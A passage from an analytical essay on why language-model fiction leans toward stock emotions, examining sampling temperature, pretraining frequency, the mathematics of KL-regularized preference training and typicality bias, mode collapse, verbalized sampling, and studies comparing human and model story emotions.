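| Love | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Grief | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| Nostalgia | 15% | 8% | 9% |
| Pride mixed with envy | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Relief mixed with shame | 8% | 2% | 0% |

The two mixed emotions fall from a fifth of the stories to none. The frequency argument needs this kind of shift, but here it comes entirely from the sampling settings. Top-p alone, at temperature 1, would have removed only relief mixed with shame and left love at about 43%.

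### A program samples tokens, not emotions

In practice, the settings act on one token at a time, and a story's emotion results from several hundred draws rather than from any single step. This considerably weakens the example above, because sharpening the choice of each token generally gives a different distribution from sharpening the choice among whole stories, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves.

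*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) compares sharpening whole texts with sharpening each token, using a language with only two tokens, *a* and *b*, and texts two tokens long. In this language, 60% of texts begin with *a*, and their second token is nearly always *a* too. The other 40% begin with *b*, and their second token is *a* or *b* equally often. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling them leaves 21% of texts beginning with *b*, while applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token leaves 31%. The results differ because the per-token method adjusts the first token using only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, regardless of what can follow.

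A low temperature can even shrink a common emotion's lead over a rarer one. Suppose that 40% of stories are about grief, split evenly among ten opening words, and 12% are about envy and all open with the same word. At temperature 0.5 the program squares the share of each opening. The ten grief openings then have a combined weight of 10 × 0.04² = 0.016, and the single envy opening has 0.12² = 0.0144. Grief goes from more than three times as common as envy to only slightly more common.

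A low temperature directly favours common wording. It favours a common emotion to the extent that people write about that emotion in set phrases. They may well write about stock emotions this way, since on Kulka's account kitsch needs a conventional style as well as a familiar subject. Writers probably have fewer ready-made sentences for a story about relief mixed with shame. But this is a guess about how people write, and the arithmetic of sampling does not settle it.

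The effect can also build up over a text. When G. and Lindsey lowered the temperature, the entropy of Llama's base model fell as the text went on, whereas at temperature 1 it stayed level. Each predictable token makes the next prediction somewhat more confident. Holtzman and colleagues found an extreme case of this in GPT-2, where each repetition of a phrase made another more likely.

Sampling settings therefore narrow the output, but they can't explain sameness already present at temperature 1, such as the many personas called Astrid.

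### Requests that leave the content open

The copying result applies separately to each prompt. Given "Write a story", a perfect model would reproduce the proportions of whatever followed similar words in its training text, which might be school exercises and posts on writing forums rather than novels. An emotion's frequency after such openings therefore matters more than its frequency in the whole corpus. A detailed request matches a much smaller part of the corpus, where an emotion that is rare overall may be the usual one. A vague request leaves nearly all of the content to the model's defaults.

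Liu and colleagues measured something similar for single tokens. They found that a model's prediction for a token w is approximately proportional to

(frequency of w in the corpus)^λ × (fit of w to the context)

When λ is 1, the model uses corpus frequency at full strength. At 0, frequency has no effect, and above 1 the model would exaggerate frequency. Liu and colleagues compared prompts that ended in "we can find the", and λ rose as the beginning changed from "In the Louvre" to vaguer phrases such as "In this world". λ was also high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and fell as the passage went on. When they switched to a different article halfway through, λ jumped back up.

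Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and with plenty of context the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a λ below zero, so it slightly suppressed common tokens. The results show models relying on frequency most when the prompt contains the least information. They don't show that a model with little information defaults to writing about grief or love, because the most frequent tokens are commas, full stops and articles.

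Default topics vary widely between models. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models openings with no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 256,000 texts, sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and leaving out the usual conversation markers. More than half of the output from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, was about programming or mathematics. Llama models wrote literary text more than anything else, but this was only 9.1% of their output. Religious text made up 4.6% of the output from DeepSeek models and less than 0.05% of the output from GPT-OSS.

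If all these models had copied human writing at large, their defaults would have been much more alike. The differences could come from each developer's mixture of training text, which would be consistent with copying, or from post-training, which these models had also gone through. G. and Lindsey's experiment separates the two causes better. They used eight prompts of the form "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1 from a base model and from its instruction-tuned counterpart. For every prompt, the base model's answers covered more different things, and its most common choice came up less often. When the request was vague, the topic depended on the base model's defaults, but those defaults were fairly broad.

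### The form of the frequency argument that survives

The modest form of the argument holds up well. Emotions that were common in the relevant part of the training text will appear in the output at roughly the same rate, and a vague request does not steer the model away from them. Copying is therefore enough to explain why some generated stories are kitsch, but it does not make kitsch the "necessary consequence" of training that Klinge and colleagues describe, because a model that copied faithfully would also produce unusual stories as often as people do.

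The stronger claim, that next-token prediction itself makes common emotions more frequent than they are in the training text, has little support. The loss penalises such exaggeration, and the known errors of base models mostly produce too much variety. But copying frequencies cannot explain the most striking repetitions either, unless the training text was very odd. No ordinary collection of human fiction has nearly as many characters named Elias as the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected.

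## The argument that preference training sharpens what was already common

If pretraining only copies frequencies, some later process must make common topics and feelings even more common, and preference training is the obvious candidate. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences favours answers that pretraining already made probable. On this account, pretraining determines which answers are typical, and preference training makes them more probable still. Much of the frequency argument would then hold, because preference training would explain the increase in probability that next-token prediction does not.

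### The optimum of reward training

RLHF gives each answer y a reward r(y) and charges the model for moving away from its starting point. For a single request, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) is the new probability, and β (beta) sets the price of moving. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

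−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z, and let π*(y) be the product divided by Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The whole expression then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

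An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose one story is twice as probable as another and β is 0.1. If both get the same reward, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If the more common story's reward is 0.1 higher, the ratio grows to 5.4 to 1, and if the rarer story's reward is 0.1 higher, it becomes the more probable of the two. DPO's objective has the same optimum.

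*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also derives this formula and concludes that the KL term prevents mode collapse, a loss of variety so severe that many samples are near-copies. The paper reasons that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is correct, but it gives little assurance of variety, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ will in practice never appear.

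### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts, the real value of an answer, v(y), and a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = v(y) + α log π₀(y)

The base model's probability serves as the measure of typicality, and α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bonus into a power:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(v(y)/β)

If many answers are equally good, as many stories about a bear might be, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. When α equals β, the exponent is 2. Three equally good stories with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same as three tokens with those starting probabilities at a temperature of 0.5. An exponent of γ acts like a temperature of 1/γ applied to whole answers. But the sharpening is part of the model's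 learned probabilities, so it remains when a user samples at temperature 1.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated assistants' answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, another large base model. An answer one standard deviation above the mean in relative typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation below it.

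In four other preference datasets, base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the four, so the result for that dataset does not measure human preferences.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the evidence for its cause is less so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a clearer answer may be both more helpful and more probable. HelpSteer consists of ordinary requests to an assistant, so it provides little evidence about which stories people prefer.

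### How much sharpening the measured bias implies

The size of the exponent is a larger problem. In the formula, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. That average is the total divided by the number of tokens, T, so their estimate implies an exponent of about 1 + α/(βT).

The original formula gives an exponent of 6.7 when α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, a value Lanchantin and colleagues used in their preference training. Allowing for length reduces the exponent to about 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.007 for an 800-token story. If stories about love were five times as probable as stories about relief mixed with shame, and each emotion counted as a single answer, an exponent of 1.007 would raise the ratio from 5 to only 5.06, while an exponent of 2 would raise it to 25.

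The topic has so little effect because it accounts for a tiny part of a long text's probability. Choosing a subject five times rarer lowers a story's log-probability by 1.6, while its 800 tokens of wording typically lower it by a thousand or more. The bias Zhang and colleagues measured is therefore mostly a preference for predictable wording. It would favour stock emotions if writers express them in especially predictable words. Raters may also like familiar subjects for their own sake, as Klinge and colleagues suppose, but the HelpSteer test was not designed to detect that.

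A much smaller β would make the bias matter more. At 0.001, the exponent for the same 800-token story would be about 1.7. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so values from different training methods are hard to compare.

### When a single answer takes nearly all the probability

Reward training can produce narrow output even without a taste for the typical. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers, a and b, under the optimum, which makes Z cancel:

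log [π*(a)/π*(b)] = log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

The first term on the right is a's initial lead. The second is the difference in reward, divided by β. The optimum has a single peak when one answer's combined score, log π₀ + r/β, is well above every other answer's.

This happens most easily when rewards differ and β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two answers start out equally probable, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model gives almost every story a slightly different score, so even differences that are mostly noise could make one story far more probable than the rest.

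If two answers earn the same reward, the second term disappears and their original ratio stays the same, whatever the value of β. An answer that began 15 times as probable as the other remains 15 times as probable. In this case, the trained model's distribution has a single peak only if the starting model's already did, or if training removed the other common answers because they earned low rewards.

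When a rarer answer earns more, β decides which answer wins. The two are equally probable when

r(b) − r(a) = β log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)]

In one simulation, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the other, which was about a seventh as probable, had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the preferred answer changes at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. When the KL term is weak, the reward can override pretraining frequency altogether. Preference training reliably sharpens what was common only if the reward also favours it, which is why typicality bias matters to the argument.

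The direction of the KL divergence may matter less than is often thought. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the mode-seeking direction that reinforcement learning minimises. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction forces a choice between peaks only when a model is too inflexible to represent them all. A flexible model can match the optimum under either direction, so the shape of the optimum matters more. Penalising the opposite divergence changes the formula for the optimum, but the optimum can still have a single peak.

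### Training can go further than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. According to the equal-reward formula, the two numbers should have kept their original proportions. Instead, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured.

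Lanchantin and colleagues explain that this can happen because, when several answers earn the same reward, giving all the probability to one earns just as much as spreading it out, so the reward does not correct a drift toward a favourite. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term only opposes. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues show that some popular training programs implement the KL term in a way that produces biased updates, so those programs do not optimise the intended formula.

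The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues with invented personas also supports this argument. Their ordinary DPO training rewarded only the format, a valid record with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Yet it made the personas less varied, especially when the model kept training on its own new output. When they added pairs in which both personas were valid and the rarer one was the winner, the attributes were up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO.

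Reward training does not always have such a large effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a reward model, then counted the functionally different answers it gave to a set of creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods. These differences are well within the margin of error. On another measure, variety in meaning fell slightly, while variety in word sequences rose. The researchers also tested a remedy that raises the reward of good but improbable answers so that all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. It gave averages of 4.14 and 4.62.

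### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If preference training has sharpened the answers to one kind of request, another kind might still bring out the base model's variety. Verbalized sampling relies on this idea. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas a model asked for a distribution gives a typical distribution, which should resemble what it learned in pretraining.

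They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. For each of 100 prompts per task, they collected 30 answers by each method. A program converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored their average dissimilarity from 0 to 100. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The computed scores below are averages over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

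| Task and measure | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, computed | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, computed | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, computed | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling increases variety in both the computed scores and the human ratings. In the computed scores, asking for a plain list provides most of the gain, about three fifths of it for stories and 85% for jokes. The human ratings show the same pattern for jokes, but readers found plain lists of stories hardly more varied than stories requested one at a time. Those readers saw work by only one model per task, on ten topics, so the difference between plain lists and verbalized sampling remains uncertain.

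*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model to give probabilities with its answers helped little on simple questions with many correct answers. With one prompt, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities in a plain list and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. With the prompt from the original verbalized sampling work, coverage was 76.3% for the plain list and 77.6% with probabilities.

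In examples from Zhang and colleagues, three stories requested separately with the opening words "Without a goodbye" all began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. In the three written with verbalized sampling, a friend announced by email that he was moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe went out, and a DJ collapsed behind his turntables. These plots are more varied, but all three are still about loss. The opening words already suggest loss, so the example can't show whether the method widens the range of emotions. The scores can't show this either, because they don't measure emotion separately.

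The extra variety sometimes reduced quality. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the stories, GPT-4.1's score fell from 59.7 to 54.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed level. More elaborate versions of the prompt, which had the model reason first or continue over several turns, generally produced better stories.

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the 50 US states with a probability for each, to test whether the method recovers what pretraining taught. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named the same few, such as California and Texas. There is no comparable frequency data for plots or mixed emotions, which are harder to count than state names.

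The mathematical argument is also weaker than the experiment. It assumes a model so collapsed that it returns the same text every time, and proves that this text could be a list with the base model's exact probabilities, but not that training would lead the model to write that list. A model writing a list also has its previous answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which would increase variety even if its probabilities were wrong.

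### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the same gap with simpler choices, where the right proportions are known. They asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of cases.

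Stating the desired proportions in the prompt did not help. When the prompt specified A with 70% probability and B with 30%, the model chose A every time, and when the percentages were reversed, it chose B. On some of these tasks, the most likely option was more than a million times as probable as the second. Restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the program allowed no more than 2.

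Across five tasks of this kind, the average error was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per request and 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single reply. The error is the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution match the correct one. The prompt already contained the right proportions and the model only had to reproduce them, which makes the 0.03 less impressive.

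A test with opinion surveys is better evidence that information about variety survives. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, specified by attributes such as age, income and party. The combined answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the whole population's answers in one reply. In a smaller set of repeated trials, the model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of person and question. It evidently had better information about how opinions vary than its individual answers suggested, although it might have learned some of the poll results during pretraining.

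Post-training appears to cause much of this failure. In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the base versions had average errors of about 0.2 on a set of simple random choices, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. Additional training alone does not seem to be the cause, since a version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining on large amounts of code had an error of only 0.17.

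These tasks are much simpler than fiction because a single token usually decides the answer. Jang and colleagues found that rewording open-ended survey questions made four models' answers considerably more varied, which fits the idea that different requests make different answers most likely. But Hamilton and Mimno also varied the wording of their request for a story, and lighthouses kept appearing.

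### Favourites that were rare to begin with

Typicality bias does not easily explain why a model would favour something that was rare in its training text. Among equally good stories, the bias raises probabilities to a power greater than 1, which never changes their order. If one name is ten times as common as another, an exponent of 2 makes it a hundred times as common. By itself, the bias should replace unusual names with ordinary ones, but Elara and Elias are far from the most common names in human fiction.

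One possible answer is that a name rare in the corpus as a whole is common in the kind of short story that base models write when asked for one. Preference training could then make the name more frequent, as it would any other common choice. This can be tested by checking whether the name is already common in the base model's stories.

Reward differences could also explain the narrowing. A reward model may give slightly higher scores to stories with literary-sounding names or atmospheric lighthouses. By the formula of GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than another needs a reward only 6.9β higher to become equally likely. That difference is 0.69 when β is 0.1 and 0.0069 when β is 0.001. This explanation still attributes the narrowing to preference training, but corpus frequency no longer determines which answer comes to dominate.

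A shared typicality bias also explains the random numbers poorly. Jang and colleagues found that the most frequent picks from 1 to 100 in five other families of instruction-tuned models were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. All these models presumably learned from broadly similar web text, so a shared bias should have produced more agreement. Differences in the developers' training data or accidents of training seem more likely to explain most of the variation.

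### Narrowing without a reward

SFT also narrows output, although it has no reward and therefore no α or β. In Jang and colleagues' comparison of three model families, error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF. In Zhang and colleagues' poem test, SFT removed more of the base model's variety than DPO did afterwards.

Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT directly. They took the difference in parameters between the OLMo 2 base model and its SFT version, scaled it up or down, and added it to the base model. The error was 0.24 with none of the difference added, 0.32 with all of it, and 0.41 with 125% of it.

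This is consistent with the result that next-token prediction copies frequencies, because SFT copies a different and much smaller body of text. If an SFT dataset contains only one answer to each request, the loss on that dataset is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. A model that fits those answers too closely will be overconfident on similar requests. It will also copy whatever its SFT examples have in common. Lanchantin and colleagues note that text generated by models is becoming a vital part of training, so an assistant may pick up another assistant's most frequent names and plots during SFT.

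Human taste could still enter during SFT, since people may write or select answers that seem typical to them, but the formula with the exponent does not describe that process. The formula also starts from the base model, whereas preference training normally starts from the SFT model. Even if typicality bias sharpens the output exactly as Zhang and colleagues propose, it may sharpen habits learned from a few thousand example answers instead of the frequencies of the pretraining corpus.

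## Whether generated stories rely on a few broad emotions

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Olmo finish short stories at four stages of its training. The base model overstated anger and curiosity and wrote little sadness or affection, while the final assistant wrote many more sentences with no clear emotion. The experiment comes close to testing two explanations for stock emotions in generated stories, and the result fits neither well: that next-token prediction already makes a base model write more about love, grief and nostalgia than human authors do, or that preference training adds this excess later.

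### Olmo's continuations of human stories

The human texts came from three collections. The largest has 3,023 stories that The New Yorker published between 1945 and 2019. Tell Me a Story has 230 stories that 28 recruited writers wrote from prompts, in workshops with feedback and revision. The other 100 stories come from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction. Li and colleagues cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had the models write the rest, to compare each continuation with the author's own.

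Four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo each generated five continuations of every opening, at temperature 1.2 with top-p 0.95. The checkpoints were the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The base model received only the opening, while the other three also received an instruction to finish the story in the same tone, style and voice.

A classifier then gave each sentence one of the GoEmotions labels. It had learned from Reddit comments, so Li and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 sentences of literary prose that GPT-5.5 had labelled. They grouped the labels into families. The "conflict" family covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, not conflict in the plot. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each family for the New Yorker stories.

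| Emotion family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other emotions | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

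Grief belongs to the sadness family and love to the warmth family. The base model produced both families at less than a quarter of the human rate, the opposite of what the argument about pretraining predicts. SFT restored sadness to about the human level and warmth to somewhat below it, and the later stages changed both only a little. The large changes were in anger and curiosity, which the base model wrote more often than the human authors did and the final assistant wrote much less often.

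The stock-emotion claim gets somewhat more support if neutral sentences are left out. Sadness and warmth together make up 21% of the emotional sentences by human authors, 4% of the base model's, 21% after SFT, 29% after DPO and 30% after RLVR. So the final assistant wrote fewer emotional sentences, but a larger share of them were sad or affectionate, as one would expect if preference training favoured familiar feelings. But most of the rise comes from the loss of anger and curiosity, since warmth never exceeded the human level. Fear and nervousness also had a larger share, at 19% of the final assistant's emotional sentences compared with 11% of the human authors', and people don't usually associate those feelings with kitsch.

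### The base model's excess of anger

Li and colleagues suggest that the base model overstated strong emotions because web text contains too much writing from emotionally charged genres. This explanation doesn't fit their other two collections very well. In Tell Me a Story, 12.2% of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with 11.2% of the human-written sentences. In StoryStar, the figures were 9.7% and 9.9%. If the training text had given the model a general tendency to produce angry writing, it should have appeared there too. The base model's excess of surprise and curiosity did appear in all three collections, including Tell Me a Story (32.7%, compared with 15.2% for human writing) and StoryStar (23.7%, compared with 13.3%).

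Some of the anger in the New Yorker continuations may be a side effect of incoherent text. Cao and colleagues found that base models' stories are already too erratic at temperature 1, and a temperature of 1.2 flattens the probabilities further. The base model's New Yorker continuations averaged 498 words in only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human authors and about 15 for the final assistant. Sentences that long suggest rambling or missing punctuation, and it is hard to know how a classifier trained on ordinary literary prose would label them.

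The difference in prompts explains a little more of the excess. Li and colleagues also tested the base model with the instruction to continue the story added as plain text before the opening. For the New Yorker stories, this lowered the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 79.0% to 68.9%. The human figure was 41.0%, so most of the excess remained. In the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference.

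Base models can also express some negative emotions less than human writers do. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gave six base models the headlines of New York Times articles and the first three words of each opening paragraph. The models' paragraphs expressed more joy and less fear and disgust than the journalists' paragraphs. These were older models at a temperature of 0.7, so the contrast with Olmo could come from the models, the sampling settings or the genre. The two results make it hard to state a general rule about which emotions next-token prediction favours.

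Continuing a story is also a weak test of what a model writes about by default. A human author had already chosen the characters and situation and written at least 40% of the sentences before Olmo continued the story. Olmo never had to choose between a story about grief and one about envy, and the frequency argument is mainly about that kind of choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that free generation might show larger effects than they found.

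### How far other assistants mute emotion

Li and colleagues describe post-training as an overcorrection, because the base model's text has more strong emotion than human writing and the post-trained model's text has less. They repeated the comparison with the base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models. Each cell below gives the percentage of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, first for human writers, then for the base model, then for the instruction-tuned model. The human figures vary slightly because the researchers recalculated them for the stories used with each model.

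| Model | The New Yorker | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | 41.0 / 79.2 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 44.9 / 19.5 | 23.2 / 33.4 / 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 / 67.6 / 38.9 | 25.4 / 43.8 / 29.1 | 22.6 / 30.0 / 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 / 68.4 / 35.3 | 25.4 / 58.4 / 55.9 | 22.6 / 57.2 / 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 / 55.1 / 32.8 | 25.4 / 48.0 / 27.9 | 22.6 / 46.9 / 24.9 |

Every base model exceeded the human level in every collection, and every assistant had a lower figure than its base model. But only Olmo's assistant was far below the human writers. The other three were close to them on the New Yorker stories and above them on the amateur ones, where Llama's assistant wrote more than twice as many of these sentences as the amateurs did. This is fairly strong evidence that post-training reduces a base model's excess, but the evidence that assistants express these emotions less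 than human writers do comes almost entirely from one model family.

Olmo's assistant also wrote at nearly the same emotional level whatever text it was continuing, although it was instructed to keep the tone. The human collections differed by 17.8 percentage points on this measure, and the assistant's continuations of them differed by 3.3. Qwen's and Gemma's assistants also varied less between collections than the human authors did, but Llama's varied more.

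Emotion was one of three things Li and colleagues measured. Another was how far the subject moved from one sentence to the next, which they calculated from an embedding of each sentence. In the New Yorker stories, human authors mixed small steps with sudden jumps. The relative variation in step size was 8% lower than in the human stories for the base model's continuations, 15% lower after SFT and 22% lower after DPO and RLVR. The average step did not shrink, so the assistant's continuations moved as far as the human stories but more evenly. Li and colleagues attribute the unevenness of the human stories to deliberate breaks, such as interruptions and unexplained jumps in time. An author can use such a break to leave a feeling unstated, but the embeddings do not show how often authors did so.

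Their third measure was style. When a checkpoint wrote five continuations of the same New Yorker opening, the style of the five varied less than half as much after DPO or RLVR as it did for the base model.

### Emotion shown through the body

Stories also differ in how they treat an emotion. The writer can name it, show it in behaviour or leave it unclear, and the ending may or may not resolve it. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in much longer stories by more recent models. They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a collection of published books, and had a Gemini model infer a writing prompt for each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the same prompts. The full set of 61,608 stories averaged about 4,750 words.

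Another model, GPT-5.1, compared 600 of the stories and proposed questions that might tell their authors apart. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the resulting 304 questions for every story. The results below are for the questions most relevant to emotion, and the models' figures are averages over all five models.

| Feature of the story | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conveys emotion through bodily sensation and metaphor | 38% | 81% |
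| Mostly conveys emotion by naming it | 29% | 8% |
| Resolves the main events through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Narrator comments on the story's themes | 52% | 77% |
| Treats the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

In an example from Russell and colleagues, a human author might write that a character felt afraid, while a model would describe a tight chest, cold sweat and dimming lamplight. This looks like the common advice to show rather than tell, applied far more often than in published authors' work. The description also fits Kulka's second criterion for kitsch, since readers recognise a tight chest immediately. But it doesn't show that the feeling itself is broad. A bodily sign can be less specific than a word, because a racing heart might mean fear, desire or rage, whereas "ashamed" is much less ambiguous. A bodily sign can also accompany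 a complicated feeling that the rest of the scene makes clear.

The endings are better evidence for the kitsch argument. The models' stories were considerably more likely to end with a character understanding or accepting something, much like the hopeful ending GPT-4o added in the kitsch reader study. Their narrators were also more likely to explain what the story meant. A story that ends with acceptance and a stated lesson leaves less room for unresolved feelings.

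The figure for morally ambivalent protagonists fits the same pattern, but it measures whether the story presents a character's choices as right or wrong, and a character can have very mixed feelings about doing something plainly good.

These contrasts probably make human and model stories look more different than they are overall. Russell and colleagues chose the features in the table from a larger set because they reliably separated the two groups, so the table leaves out similarities. The human stories were also longer on average than those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, which left more room for subplots and complications. The labels seem reasonably sound. Two people checked 240 of Gemini's answers and agreed with about 86% of them on average, though those answers covered only 12 stories.

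The preference for bodily description also complicates the study of Olmo. Li and colleagues argue that their classifier's mistakes can only have hidden differences between human and model text, because they used the same classifier on both. When they simulated errors at the classifier's measured rate, a true gap of about 20 percentage points shrank to 10.3. Their argument assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text, but they measured its errors on literary prose that included none of the continuations from the experiment. If assistants write "her chest tightened" where a human author would write "she was afraid", the classifier may mislabel emotional sentences as neutral more often in the assistants' text.

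One of their own examples shows how this could happen. A painter wakes after an uncanny episode in which a painted room seemed to enter ordinary life. In the final assistant's continuation, he sits up slowly with creaking joints and feels strangely refreshed. The classifier marked about two thirds of this continuation as neutral, compared with about a third of the human author's. But a reader might well find it unsettling that the painter feels refreshed after such a night.

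### Happy words and tidy endings

Early ChatGPT stories were cheerful. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) asked German students to write a story of up to 400 words that was as entertaining as possible. Each student had a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. Words that a word-counting program classed as positive emotion made up 5.46% of ChatGPT's text and 3.60% of the students'. Negative emotion words made up 2.08% of ChatGPT's text and 1.87% of the students', a difference that could be due to chance.

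Appel and colleagues had suspected that the generated stories might lack bittersweet moments, which would make them less moving or thought-provoking. They gave each of 380 readers one story without saying who wrote it. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers found the generated stories and the students' stories equally moving and thought-provoking, at 3.59, and enjoyed them about equally. They were slightly more absorbed in the students' stories, which they rated 4.90, compared with 4.65 for the generated ones. The higher rate of positive words did not explain that difference, which the researchers linked to the students' greater use of personal pronouns.

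The model is now several generations old, and Olmo's continuations do not show the same excess. In the New Yorker stories, the share of sentences expressing warmth stayed slightly below the human level at every stage after pretraining. The request for entertainment may also have contributed to the excess. The students received it too, but an assistant could respond to "entertaining" with cheerful writing more consistently than 100 different people would.

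*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study of protagonists, gives some support to the idea that generated stories move toward emotional resolution. The researchers collected 200 stories from a Reddit forum and had eight models write 4,400 stories from prompts based on them. The models, none of them recent, were GPT-4o-mini and seven versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral. A Llama model then classified each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory, such as natural versus stylised and changing versus unchanging.

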